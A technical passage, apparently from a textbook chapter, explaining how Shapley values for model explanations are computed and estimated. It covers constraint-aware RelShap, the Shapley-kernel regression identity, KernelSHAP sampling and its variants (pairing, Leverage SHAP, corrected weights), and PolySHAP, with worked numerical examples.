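Some dependence between features is exact, so an analyst does not need to estimate it. In a table with both age and life stage, for example, each age determines one life stage. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes such constraints from the database, the query that built the table, or the data, and uses them to restrict the values that can replace absent features. It can do this with any removal rule and uses the marginal rule by default. For a rejected 35-year-old loan applicant, the ordinary marginal calculation gave life stage the largest share, 0.23, partly because it combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older". With the constraints, life stage had a share of zero and age ranked first.

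A linear example shows how credit moves between features. Let x1 be any whole number from 1 to 8 with equal probability, let x2 be half of x1 rounded up, and let f = x1 + x2. For the input (8, 4), the marginal Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 3.5 and 1.5. The paper's appendix computes x2 from x1 when x1 is present, but draws x1 from all eight values when only x2 is present. The shares become 4.25 and 0.75, so half of the credit for x2 has moved to x1. This calculation allows impossible pairs such as (1, 4). The paper's general definition allows only valid inputs, so x1 would have to be 7 or 8 when x2 is 4, and the shares would be 2.75 and 2.25. The direction in which credit moves therefore depends on how strictly the analyst applies the constraint. Both versions would also give x1 a share if the model used only x2, which violates Dummy.

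Lee and colleagues tested RelShap on a predictor that used only age for valid inputs but also responded to life stage for impossible ones. The marginal rule produced impossible inputs in 31.8% of coalitions, an estimate of the conditional rule in 4.8%, and ManifoldShap, which restricts the inputs to an estimated region of realistic data, in 5.1%. RelShap produced none and always ranked age first. Because the predictor's fault was built to appear only on inputs that RelShap never evaluates, the test shows that RelShap protects against this fault but not how often real models have it. On nine datasets, standard estimators violated at least one constraint in an average of 64% to 74% of coalitions, depending on the estimator and the data.

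The constraints can also save model runs. Once age is present, adding life stage changes nothing, so the coalitions with and without life stage need only one evaluation. With three features and one such dependency, the number of distinct coalitions falls from eight to six, and reusing the evaluations leaves the RelShap values unchanged. The method relies on the constraints being true, but in a small dataset two columns can appear to determine each other by chance. Lee and colleagues recommend that users inspect the constraints first. They have not yet tested whether people find the resulting explanations better.

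## Why a weighted regression returns the Shapley values

Once an analyst has chosen a removal rule, they can code each coalition as a row of zeros and ones and get the Shapley values from a weighted regression of the coalitions' values on these rows.

### The theorem

A linear function of these zeros and ones has an intercept c_0 and one coefficient per player:

g(S) = c_0 + Σ_{i in S} c_i

Suppose g must match v exactly for no players and for all players. The first condition sets c_0 to v(no players). The second makes the other coefficients add up to the total to divide, D = v(all players) − v(no players). Many linear functions meet both conditions. Among them, the regression selects the one with the smallest weighted squared error on the remaining 2^n − 2 coalitions:

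Σ_S k(S) · (v(S) − g(S))²

The coefficients c_1 to c_n of this function are the Shapley values if the weights are

k(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

Here C(n,|S|) is the number of coalitions with |S| players, and k is the Shapley kernel.

Game theorists knew this result long before machine-learning researchers used it. *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games* reports that M. Keane posed and solved a weighted least-squares problem of this type in 1968. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) credits Charnes and co-authors with the general solution for positive weights that depend only on coalition size. They published it in 1988 and showed that one choice of weights gives the Shapley value.

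Faigle and Grabisch also prove that every rule whose shares are linear in the game solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints. Other linear rules are therefore best fits too. The kernel distinguishes the Shapley value from them, and this kernel is chosen because its solution satisfies Shapley's axioms.

### What the kernel does

The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, the weights are:

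| Players present | Coalitions of that size | Weight of each | Weight of that size in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1000 | 1.000 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.563 |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 | 0.429 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 0.360 |

A coalition of one player has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite, which amounts to requiring an exact match.

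The pattern comes from how the regression distinguishes two players i and j. Only coalitions that contain one of them without the other provide information about the difference between their coefficients. With ten players, 2 of the 10 single-player coalitions do so for any given pair, compared with 140 of the 252 five-player coalitions. The kernel compensates for the difference in numbers, as an equivalent form of it makes clear:

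k(S) = 1 / [ n · C(n−2,|S|−1) ]

There are C(n−2,|S|−1) coalitions of size |S| that contain i but not j. Their weights sum to 1/n at every size, so each size has the same influence on the comparison.

An analyst could therefore fit a separate regression for each coalition size from 1 to n − 1, with the same two exact-match conditions, and take the plain average of the coefficients. In the running example, f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, the single-player coalitions alone give coefficients of 6, 2 and 2, and the pairs alone give 2, 4 and 4. Their averages are the Shapley values 4, 3 and 3.

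Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change the solution, so papers write the kernel with different constants. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses the second form without the factor 1/n. Faigle and Grabisch print C(n−2,|S|−1), the reciprocal of the correct weight. The error does not affect the running example, because with three players both versions weight all six inner coalitions equally.

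It does show up in a model with four features. An example is f = 12·x1·x2·x3, which ignores x4, evaluated at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros.

| Weights for sizes 1, 2 and 3 | Features 1, 2 and 3, each | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1 (Shapley kernel) | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 (equal) | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 1 (reciprocal) | 3.5 | 1.5 |

All three rows add up to 12, but only the Shapley kernel gives the unused feature a value of 0. With equal weights on all 16 coalitions and no exact-match conditions, the coefficients would be 3, 3, 3 and 0. These are the Banzhaf values, which average a player's marginal contributions equally over all coalitions of the other players. They add up to 9, which leaves 3 units of the prediction unassigned.

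### Deriving the solution

Let r(S) = v(S) − g(S) be the residual, the part of a coalition's value that the linear function misses. Suppose someone moves a small amount from player j's coefficient to player i's. The total stays at D, the residuals of coalitions with i but not j fall, and the residuals of coalitions with j but not i rise. At the minimum, such a move cannot reduce the weighted squared error in either direction. This requires

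Σ_{S containing i} k(S) · r(S) = λ for every player i

In this condition and the rest of the derivation, S runs over the inner coalitions, all those except the empty and full ones. The number λ is the same for all players and equals the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on the total, up to a constant factor. Because the squared error is convex in the coefficients, any coefficients that meet this condition and add up to D minimise the error.

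To solve for the coefficients, let t_i be the sum of k(S)·(v(S) − v(no players)) over the coalitions that contain i. Let M_ij be the total weight of the coalitions that contain both i and j. Writing out the residuals turns the condition into n linear equations:

Σ_j M_ij · c_j = t_i − λ

Normally, solving these equations would mean inverting the matrix M. But the weights depend only on coalition size, so all the diagonal entries of M are equal and all the off-diagonal entries have a common value m. The difference M_ii − M_ij is the total weight of the coalitions that contain i but not j. Each of the n − 1 sizes contributes 1/n to it, so

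M = ((n−1)/n) · I + m · J

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. With three players, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 1/3.

Multiplying J by the coefficients gives their sum in every row, and the constraint already sets that sum to D. Equation i therefore contains only one unknown coefficient:

((n−1)/n) · c_i + m · D = t_i − λ

Both m·D and λ are the same for every player. Choosing λ so that the coefficients add up to D gives the closed-form solution, in which t̄ is the average of t_1 to t_n:

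c_i = D/n + (n/(n−1)) · (t_i − t̄)

Each player starts with an equal part of the total and then gains or loses according to how t_i compares with the average.

Collecting the terms that multiply each v(S) shows that this is the Shapley value. If S contains i, the factor is k(S)·(n − |S|)/(n − 1), which simplifies to (|S| − 1)!·(n − |S|)!/n!. If S does not contain i, the factor is −k(S)·|S|/(n − 1), which simplifies to −|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. These are the weights in the subset formula, where v(S) has a plus sign if S is the coalition just after i joins and a minus sign if S is the coalition just before. The term D/n supplies the full and empty coalitions, and the v(no players) terms inside t_i and t̄ cancel. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2025) proves the theorem from the same matrix structure, with a kernel that omits the constant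 n − 1.

Covert and Lee give a more general solution that works for any invertible M. In the present notation, with **1** as a column of ones and ᵀ for the transpose, it is

c = M⁻¹ · ( t − **1** · (**1**ᵀM⁻¹t − D) / (**1**ᵀM⁻¹**1**) )

The term M⁻¹t is the best fit without the constraint on the total, and the rest corrects the coefficients so that they add up to D. In the running example, the unconstrained fit gives 2.8, 1.8 and 1.8, which add up to 6.4, and the correction adds 1.2 to each. With the full set of coalitions, the correction is the same for every player, so the constraint does not affect the differences between their coefficients. A sample of coalitions requires the general form because it usually lacks the symmetry that makes M easy to invert.

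### The three-feature model

In the running example, each of the six inner coalitions has weight 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3. The linear function with the Shapley values as coefficients is g = 4·z1 + 3·z2 + 3·z3, where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise.

| Features present | v(S) | Linear fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
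| 1 and 3 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The coalitions containing feature 1 have residuals of 0, −3 and −3. For feature 2 and for feature 3, the residuals are −3, −3 and 0. Each set sums to −6, so with equal weights the condition for a minimum holds. Any other division of the 10 units has a larger error. For example, coefficients of 4, 4 and 2 raise the sum of squared residuals from 36 to 40.

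The closed form gives the same answer without a guess. The coalitions that contain feature 1 have values of 4, 4 and 4, so t_1 = 12/3 = 4. Those that contain feature 2 have values of 0, 4 and 6, so t_2 = 10/3, and t_3 is the same. The average of t_1, t_2 and t_3 is 32/9. Feature 1 receives 10/3 + (3/2)·(4 − 32/9) = 4, and the other two features receive 10/3 + (3/2)·(10/3 − 32/9) = 3 each.

### LIME's local linear fit

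Machine-learning researchers came to the identity through LIME, an explanation method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME switches on and off parts of an input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a linear function to the outputs and uses the coefficients as the explanation. The fit gives more weight to versions close to the original input and usually penalizes complicated explanations.

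Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME's weights and penalty had been chosen heuristically. They worked out that with squared error, no penalty and weights from the Shapley kernel, the regression would return the Shapley values, and called this method Kernel SHAP. They say in a footnote that they discovered the parallel with the 1988 work while preparing the paper.

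LIME gives larger weights to coalitions with more features present, whereas the Shapley kernel gives a coalition and its complement the same weight. Suppose that, in the running example, the weight halves with each absent feature, from 1 for the full coalition to 1/8 for the empty one. With no penalty and no exact-match conditions, the regression returns coefficients of 4, 4 and 4 and an intercept of −8/3. The coefficients add up to 12 instead of 10, and the fitted value for the original input is 9.33. The coefficients for features 2 and 3 are larger than their Shapley values because, under this weighting, each feature's effect is measured mostly with the other present.

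LIME's coefficients reasonably summarize how the model responds when a few features are removed from this input, and a user who wants that summary doesn't need the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee object that the coefficients can violate efficiency or consistency, which matters to someone who wants to divide the prediction among the features.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to assign credit in simple cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 with fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the most common answer among 30 participants matched the Shapley values of 1 for each symptom. But any rule that treats the symptoms alike and divides the whole score gives the same answer, so the result supports symmetry and efficiency as intuitive requirements. The choice of kernel doesn't affect this result, because with two players both inner coalitions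 have the same weight.

### Exact coefficients from an inexact fit

In the running example, the linear function is off by 3 units on four of the six inner coalitions, yet its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. No coefficients could remove these residuals, because features 2 and 3 interact and a linear function has no term for their interaction. The fit is perfect only when the game has no interactions, so a large residual does not mean that the Shapley values are wrong.

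Because of the residuals, the shares do not predict the values of smaller coalitions, as was also true in the R² game. The model 4·x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 has the same Shapley values as the running example, but feature 2 alone is worth 3 in this model and 0 in the running example. The residuals also affect methods built on the regression. In a sample of coalitions, they no longer balance across players, which causes estimation error. In training, they keep the loss above zero even when a network outputs the correct shares.

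The identity does not reduce the computation needed for an exact answer. The matrix M depends only on the number of players, but computing t_1 to t_n requires the value of every coalition. Lundberg and Lee give the complexity of the full regression as O(2^n + n³). The first term is larger from ten players upwards, and evaluating the coalitions soon accounts for almost all of the computation.

The regression is useful because least squares can fit any set of coalitions that is varied enough to determine the coefficients. Each model run then helps estimate the shares of all n players, whereas a marginal contribution takes two runs and helps estimate only one player's share.

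## Estimating the values from a sample of coalitions

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP reduces computation by fitting the regression to a sample of coalitions, often a few hundred or a few thousand, instead of all of them.

### KernelSHAP step by step

1. Run the model with no players and with all players. The two results fix the intercept and the total D that the shares must add up to.
2. Draw a coalition. Its size s comes first, with probability proportional to 1/(s·(n − s)), and then s players at random. This gives every coalition a probability proportional to its Shapley kernel weight.
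3. Fill in the absent players with the removal rule, run the model and record v(S).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Find the coefficients that add up to D and have the smallest squared error over the draws.

Every draw has the same weight in step 5 because the kernel weights already set the probability of drawing each coalition. An analyst who uses other probabilities must weight each draw by the coalition's kernel weight divided by the probability of drawing it.

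Permutation sampling instead averages each player's marginal contributions over a random sample of joining orders. In *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, Olsen and Jullum (2024) consider it less efficient than the regression, which uses every computed coalition value to estimate every player's Shapley value.

Permutation sampling has an advantage over KernelSHAP for players that do not interact with others. In the running example, f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, feature 1 adds 4 in every order, so permutation sampling always estimates its share exactly. If KernelSHAP samples only the coalitions {2} and {3}, which are both worth 0, it gives feature 1 a share of 10 instead of 4, and gives the other two features 0. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, lean towards permutation sampling because its paired form recovers additive structure that paired KernelSHAP can miss.

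KernelSHAP users choose how many coalitions to sample, which background data to use, whether to pair coalitions, and when to stop. The background data are the rows that supply replacement values under the marginal rule. A smaller background set needs fewer model runs but defines a slightly different game, and sampling more coalitions does not correct the difference.

Computation time is a bigger problem when explaining a model's performance over a whole dataset, because each v(S) is an average over all the data. Covert and Lee draw one random data point with each coalition instead. This makes the individual values noisier, but in their tests the versions that computed the full average each time were too slow to converge.

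### Pairing on the three-feature model

Paired sampling evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement. Suppose a sample from the running example contains only {1} and {2}, without their complements. The regression sets the first two coefficients to the values of these coalitions, 4 and 0, and assigns the remaining 6 units to feature 3. The estimate is (4, 0, 6), while the Shapley values are (4, 3, 3).

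The complements are {2, 3}, with a value of 6, and {1, 3}, with a value of 4. Since the shares must add up to 10, {2, 3} implies a share of 4 for feature 1, which agrees with {1}. {1, 3} implies a share of 6 for feature 2, while {2} implies 0. Least squares gives feature 2 the average, 3, which leaves 3 for feature 3. The estimate is now exact, although the sample omits two of the six inner coalitions.

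Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two players and the sample determines all the coefficients. The second condition matters because a coalition and its complement restrict the same sum of shares. For example, the pair {1} and {2, 3} fixes feature 1's share but not how features 2 and 3 split the rest. A unique solution for n players needs at least n − 1 pairs, or 2(n − 1) coalitions.

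### Bias and variance

KernelSHAP uses the sample to estimate both the matrix and the vector in the regression solution. The matrix records which players appear together, and the vector combines the coalitions with their values. Covert and Lee observed that the matrix can be computed exactly from the drawing probabilities. Each player is present in half of the draws on average, and the probability that two given players are both present depends only on n. Their unbiased KernelSHAP uses the exact matrix and estimates only the vector. The resulting estimate is linear in the sampled values, so its expected value equals the Shapley values.

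But the exact matrix makes individual estimates much less accurate. For the model 4·x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3, which has no interactions, the original method recovers 4, 3 and 3 from the coalitions {1} and {2} alone. The unbiased version returns 5.83, 4.33 and −0.17 from the same coalitions, because its matrix is calculated as if feature 3 were present in half of the draws, when it was present in none.

Covert and Lee compared how many samples each version needed to reach the same mean squared error, using 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table gives these numbers relative to the original version with pairing.

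| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original version nine times faster on average. If these figures count each pair as one sample, the saving in model runs is half as large.

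Adding a constant to the model's output also changes the unbiased version's estimates. In the running example, adding 100 to every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged, but the unbiased estimate based on the coalitions {1} and {2} goes from (7.33, 1.33, 1.33) to (57.33, 51.33, −98.67). Pairing cancels the constant, which may explain why it helped the unbiased version so much on the German credit data.

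With 256 samples, the original version's mean bias rounded to 0.0000 on all three datasets where Covert and Lee measured it. Its mean variance was between 0.0002 and 0.0007, compared with 0.0125 to 0.2561 for the unbiased version. Covert and Lee therefore recommend the original, although they could not determine whether it was strictly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich say it is not, because a sample of any size has some chance of leaving the coefficients undetermined. The objection is technical, since that chance becomes negligible in large samples.

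Covert and Lee also prove that pairing reduces the variance of the unbiased version under a condition on the game. They also claim that pairing reduces the variance of each individual Shapley value in every game, but their proof covers only the vector of values, and the claim does not hold for individual values. For the model x1 − x2, with an unused third feature and a baseline of zeros, the complement of each sampled coalition gives the same estimate as the coalition itself, so pairing doubles the number of runs without reducing the error.

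### Standard errors and a stopping test

The error of KernelSHAP shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Covert and Lee observed this rate, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it, along with a formula for the standard errors. In a test with four players, the formula closely matched the spread of 1,000 simulated estimates at 256 draws or more. But four players form only 14 inner coalitions, so 256 draws is a large sample for that game.

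Covert and Lee's own method estimates the variance without the formula. It divides the draws into batches of m, solves the regression separately for each batch, and measures how much the batch estimates vary. The variance of the estimate from all N draws is then about m/N times the variance between batches. Each batch must be large enough to determine the coefficients.

Their test stops the sampling when

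largest standard error < t · (largest share − smallest share)

with t = 0.01, for example. The same quantities give a forecast of the remaining work. If the largest standard error is 5% of the range after 1,000 draws, reaching 1% takes about 25 times as many, or 25,000. In their experiments, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as the samples accumulated.

The test does not guarantee a correct ranking. If the shares range from 0 to 10, sampling can stop with a standard error just under 0.1, which is too large to rank two features whose shares differ by 0.05. When all the shares are nearly equal, the range is close to zero, so sampling may never stop. The standard errors do not include error from a small background set.

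### Drawing every coalition size equally often

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, which Musco and Witter call a heuristic. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, samples coalitions by their leverage scores. A row's leverage score measures how strongly the row influences its own fitted value, and so how hard it would be to replace with other rows. For a matrix X with rows x, the score is x·(XᵀX)⁻¹·xᵀ, with a pseudo-inverse if XᵀX has no inverse.

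Computing these scores directly would require all 2^n − 2 rows, but Musco and Witter found a short formula. They first build the constraint on the total into the rows. Let z be the row of zeros and ones for coalition S, and let w(S) = 1/(C(n,s)·s·(n − s)), the Shapley kernel without the constant n − 1. The new row is √w(S)·(z − s/n), where s/n comes off every entry. For these rows, XᵀX simply multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by 1/n, so the leverage score is n times the row's squared length. The squared length of z − s/n is s·(n − s)/n, which gives

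ℓ(S) = n · w(S) · s·(n − s)/n = 1/C(n,s)

Each of the C(n,s) coalitions of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(n,s), so the scores for each size add up to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then choosing that many players at random. With 100 players, coalitions of 1 or 99 players make up 2% of the draws, compared with 19.5% in KernelSHAP. With three players, the two methods sample coalitions with the same probabilities.

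Leverage SHAP also uses pairing and never draws the same pair twice. It weights each coalition in the regression by w(S) divided by the probability of including it, so the change in sampling does not alter the values it estimates.

### What the guarantee depends on

Let R be the weighted squared error of the true Shapley values over all inner coalitions, with weights w(S), which is the smallest possible for shares with that total. Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated shares have an error of at most (1 + ε)·R if the expected number of model runs is of the order

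n·log(n/δ) + n/(ε·δ)

For fixed ε and δ, the computation required grows only slightly faster than the number of players. Their proof also implies that the squared distance between the estimated and true shares is at most ε·n·R. In the running example, R is 36/6 = 6, so the bound is 18·ε. In a game without interactions, R is zero and the estimate is exact.

Musco and Witter state the bound in terms of γ, the ratio of R to the part of the game that the linear function explains. The median γ was between 0.27 and 0.40 on four small datasets. When they constructed games with a larger γ, the errors of both KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP rose.

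The theorem leaves out the constant factor in the number of runs, so users can't calculate from it how many coalitions to draw. It also doesn't guarantee that each share will be within, say, 10% of its true value. Musco and Witter explain why no efficient method can guarantee this for every game. If v is zero for all coalitions except one, the Shapley values are not all zero, but finding that coalition can require trying every coalition. A stopping test also can't detect what the sample has missed.

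### Measured gains from Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter tested the estimators on tree models, for which a specialised algorithm gives the exact Shapley values. The table shows the mean error with ten coalitions per feature on two of their eight datasets. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and exact Shapley values, divided by the sum of the squared exact values.

| Estimator | Adult, 12 features | Communities, 101 features |
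|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.0673 | 0.1200 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.0531 | 0.0670 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.0118 | 0.0312 |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | 0.0099 | 0.0233 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0061 | 0.0249 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0048 | 0.0156 |

Pairing accounts for most of the improvement. On Communities, pairing reduces KernelSHAP's error by 79%, while drawing the sizes uniformly without pairing reduces it by 44%.

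Over all the datasets and sample sizes where neither method was exact, Leverage SHAP had on average 50.2% of the squared error of the SHAP package's version, which means its typical distance from the true values was about 30% smaller. The average includes very large gains on small problems. On the four datasets with at least 60 features, Leverage SHAP had between 48% and 76% of the package's squared error.

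Musco and Witter also added random noise to the coalition values to imitate a removal rule that averages over a small sample. Leverage SHAP still had the lowest error among the three main methods in every setting.

### Replacing random weights with their expected values

A sample with repeated draws gives some coalitions more weight by chance. Two coalitions of five players have the same Shapley kernel weight, but if one appears three times and the other once, it counts three times as much in the regression. Olsen and Jullum remove this source of error by replacing the count with its expected value, given that the coalition appeared at least once. If p is the probability of drawing the coalition and L is the number of draws, the new weight is proportional to

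p / (1 − (1 − p)^L)

The denominator is the probability that the coalition appears in the sample at least once. With ten players and 100 draws, a one-player coalition that appears is drawn 2.28 times on average, and a five-player coalition that appears is drawn 1.01 times. Their kernel weights differ by a factor of 70, but their corrected weights differ by a factor of only 2.2. Most five-player coalitions are missing from the sample, so the few in it must also represent the missing ones. Olsen and Jullum found that uncorrected kernel weights worked poorly unless the sample contained nearly all coalitions. For paired samples, the denominator becomes 1 − (1 − 2p)^(L/2).

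They also examined the SHAP package, which includes all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes when the budget allows and samples the rest. Version 0.46.0, the latest in February 2025, did not pair coalitions that contain exactly half of the players, which affects only games with an even number of players. This missing pairing may be why plain paired KernelSHAP did better than the package on the 12-feature Adult data in Musco and Witter's test.

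Olsen and Jullum's best method combines the package's approach with consistent pairing and the corrected weights. In tests using the conditional removal rule, it reached the same accuracy with 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the package and 50% to 95% fewer than unpaired KernelSHAP.

Sampling without replacement also prevents random repeats. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a procedure for this, with a matching bootstrap method for the standard errors. The procedure was about as accurate as the improved KernelSHAP in the R package shapr, so avoiding repeats may add little accuracy once the weights are good.

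### One framework for the estimators

By 2025, Unbiased KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP had theoretical guarantees, but KernelSHAP had no error bounds for a finite sample. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) address this gap by analysing KernelSHAP and related estimators together. These estimators differ in how they draw coalitions and in whether they solve a regression on the sample or use the exact matrix.

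*Adalina* (2026) restates the framework's formula for estimators with the exact matrix. For a single player, it simplifies to

φ_i ≈ D/n + average over draws of [ n / (q_s·s·(n − s)) · (z_i − s/n) · (v(S) − λ·s) ]

Here q_s is the probability of drawing size s, z_i is 1 if player i is present and 0 otherwise, and λ is any fixed number. Setting q_s to KernelSHAP's probabilities and λ to zero gives Covert and Lee's unbiased estimator. Setting q_s to 1/(n − 1) gives a version in which every size is equally likely.

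λ does not affect the average estimate, because z_i − s/n averages to zero over all coalitions of the same size, but it does affect the variance. A constant in the model's output likewise adds noise to the unbiased version, because it multiplies a factor that is zero only on average.

### Signs of a poor estimate

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with a different random seed. In the running example, 12 of the 15 possible samples of two different inner coalitions determine the shares. Feature 2 receives 0 in half of these 12 samples and 6 in the other half, so it can rank first or last depending on the seed. Feature 1 receives 4 in ten of them, 10 in one and −2 in another. The shares average exactly (4, 3, 3) over all 12, so an estimator can be right on average and still give a misleading explanation from a single sample.

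The other three samples each consist of a coalition and its complement, so they don't determine a unique solution. Some solvers return an answer anyway, usually the one with the smallest coefficients. Given {1} and {2, 3}, such a solver divides the remaining 6 units equally between features 2 and 3. This is correct here only because the two features have equal Shapley values.

A sample can also determine the coefficients so weakly that small changes in the coalition values cause large changes in the shares. An analyst can detect this from the eigenvalues of XᵀX, computed from the weighted rows that Leverage SHAP uses. With the full set of coalitions, one eigenvalue is zero because of the constraint and the rest are equal. If the smallest of the rest is close to zero in the sample, the fit is ill-conditioned and needs more coalitions.

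The number of coalitions needed depends on more than the number of players. For a boosted-tree model with 10 features, Olsen and Jullum's best methods needed about 100 to 500 of the 1,024 coalitions to reach what the researchers considered satisfactory accuracy. For a random forest that rated red wine from 11 features, the methods needed about 800 of 2,048 for a low average error, although 100 to 200 were enough for the three predictions examined individually. For a linear model with 20 features, the number needed ranged from 2,000 to 300,000 and rose with the correlation between the features.

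### A reasonable default

With up to about 12 players, a user can often evaluate all the coalitions, at most 4,096, and avoid sampling error. For larger games, paired KernelSHAP without a penalty on the coefficients is a good default. The user can start with 100 coalitions per player, which matches the lower end of Olsen and Jullum's range for 20 features, and add more until the largest standard error is below 1% of the range of the shares. The user can then repeat the calculation with a second seed and the same background data. If two features change places between the two runs, the explanation should not rank one above the other.

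According to its description (Mayer and Watson, 2025, *Kernel SHAP*), version 0.9.1 of the R package kernelshap calculates exact values when there are few enough features and otherwise keeps sampling until the standard errors are small enough. It offers both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling.

The Python package shapiq requires more decisions from the user. According to its documentation as of June 2026, its KernelSHAP pairs coalitions only if the user sets `pairing_trick=True`. The `budget` argument limits the number of coalitions, and `random_state` sets the seed. The `sampling_weights` argument controls how often each coalition size occurs, so a user can draw the sizes uniformly, as in Leverage SHAP. The documentation lists no stopping rule for this estimator, so the user has to compare results across seeds and increase the budget until the results agree.

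## Fitting interactions or trees to reduce the sampling error

KernelSHAP's estimates vary from sample to sample because a linear function cannot exactly fit a game with interactions, and its residuals do not cancel out in a sample. Fitting a richer function with smaller residuals can reduce this error without more model runs, as long as that function's Shapley values are easy to compute.

### Interactions as Möbius terms

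The Möbius transform writes a game as a sum of terms, one for each group of players. The term for a group T is the part of v(T) that remains after subtracting the terms of all smaller groups inside T:

m(T) = Σ_{L inside T} (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v(L)

Here L runs over all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself. The value of a coalition is the sum of the terms of all groups it contains. In the running example, f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, the formula gives m({1}) = 4 and m({2,3}) = 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. All other terms are zero. For example, m({1,2,3}) = 10 − (4 + 4 + 6) + (4 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 0, because no part of the output depends on all three features together.

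Splitting each term equally among the members of its group gives the Shapley values:

φ_i = Σ_{T containing i} m(T) / |T|

This follows from the axioms. Consider a game in which every coalition containing T has value m(T) and all others have value 0. Players outside T are null players, so they receive nothing. The members of T are symmetric and their shares must add up to m(T), so each receives m(T)/|T|. By linearity, a player's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the groups. In the example, feature 1 receives 4, and features 2 and 3 each receive half of 6.

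Computing every Möbius term requires the values of all 2^n coalitions. An estimator can only fit some of the terms to a sample.

### Fitting a polynomial

PolySHAP adds columns to the KernelSHAP regression for groups of players that the user chooses. The column for {2,3} is 1 when both players are present and 0 otherwise. The coefficients must still add up to the total. After the fit, PolySHAP splits each group's coefficient equally among its members.

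Suppose the sample in the running example contains only {1}, {2} and {3}, whose values are 4, 0 and 0. KernelSHAP returns shares of 6, 2 and 2. Adding a column for {2,3} gives feature 1 a coefficient of 4 and the pair a coefficient of 6, which yields the exact shares of 4, 3 and 3. If the added column is for {1,2}, the fit assigns the remaining 6 units to the wrong pair and returns shares of 7, 3 and 0, which are less accurate than those from the linear fit.

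Fumagalli and colleagues prove that PolySHAP returns the exact Shapley values for any list of groups once the regression includes every coalition. For example, {1,2} is a wrong choice of group because features 1 and 2 do not interact. With a column for {1,2} and all eight coalitions, the coefficients are 2.5, 1.5 and 3 for the single features and 3 for the pair. Splitting the pair's coefficient equally between features 1 and 2 again gives shares of 4, 3 and 3.

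This is because the Shapley values are the coefficients of the best linear fit to the game, and a best fit is a projection. Projecting a point in a room onto the floor, and then onto a line drawn on the floor, gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the line. In the same way, the best linear fit to the polynomial is also the best linear fit to the game.

The number of coefficients grows quickly with the size of the groups:

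| Players | Up to pairs | Up to groups of three | Up to groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 105 | 469 | 1,470 |
| 30 | 465 | 4,525 | 31,930 |
| 101 | 5,151 | 171,801 | 4,254,726 |

PolySHAP needs more sampled coalitions than coefficients, and the time to solve the regression grows with the number of coalitions times the square of the number of coefficients. For larger games, Fumagalli and colleagues include only some of the groups of three.

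The tests of PolySHAP covered random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images and text. With paired sampling, adding all groups of three features reduced KernelSHAP's mean squared error by a factor of about 60 on census data with 14 features and about 1,900 on real-estate data with 15. The reduction was only 25% for a language model that rated film reviews from 14 words, where adding half of these groups worked better than adding all of them. With 60 or more features, the available model runs allowed few groups of three, so the gains were modest. At this size, other estimators also ranked the features more accurately than PolySHAP, probably because PolySHAP misranked those with small Shapley values.

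### Why pairs add nothing to paired sampling

These gains begin with groups of three because adding pairs makes no difference under paired sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired KernelSHAP, which solves a much smaller regression, gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs if the sample determines all the coefficients. In their experiments, groups of four likewise gave no further improvement over groups of three.

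Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain both results by splitting the game into two parts. With S' as the complement of S, the parts are

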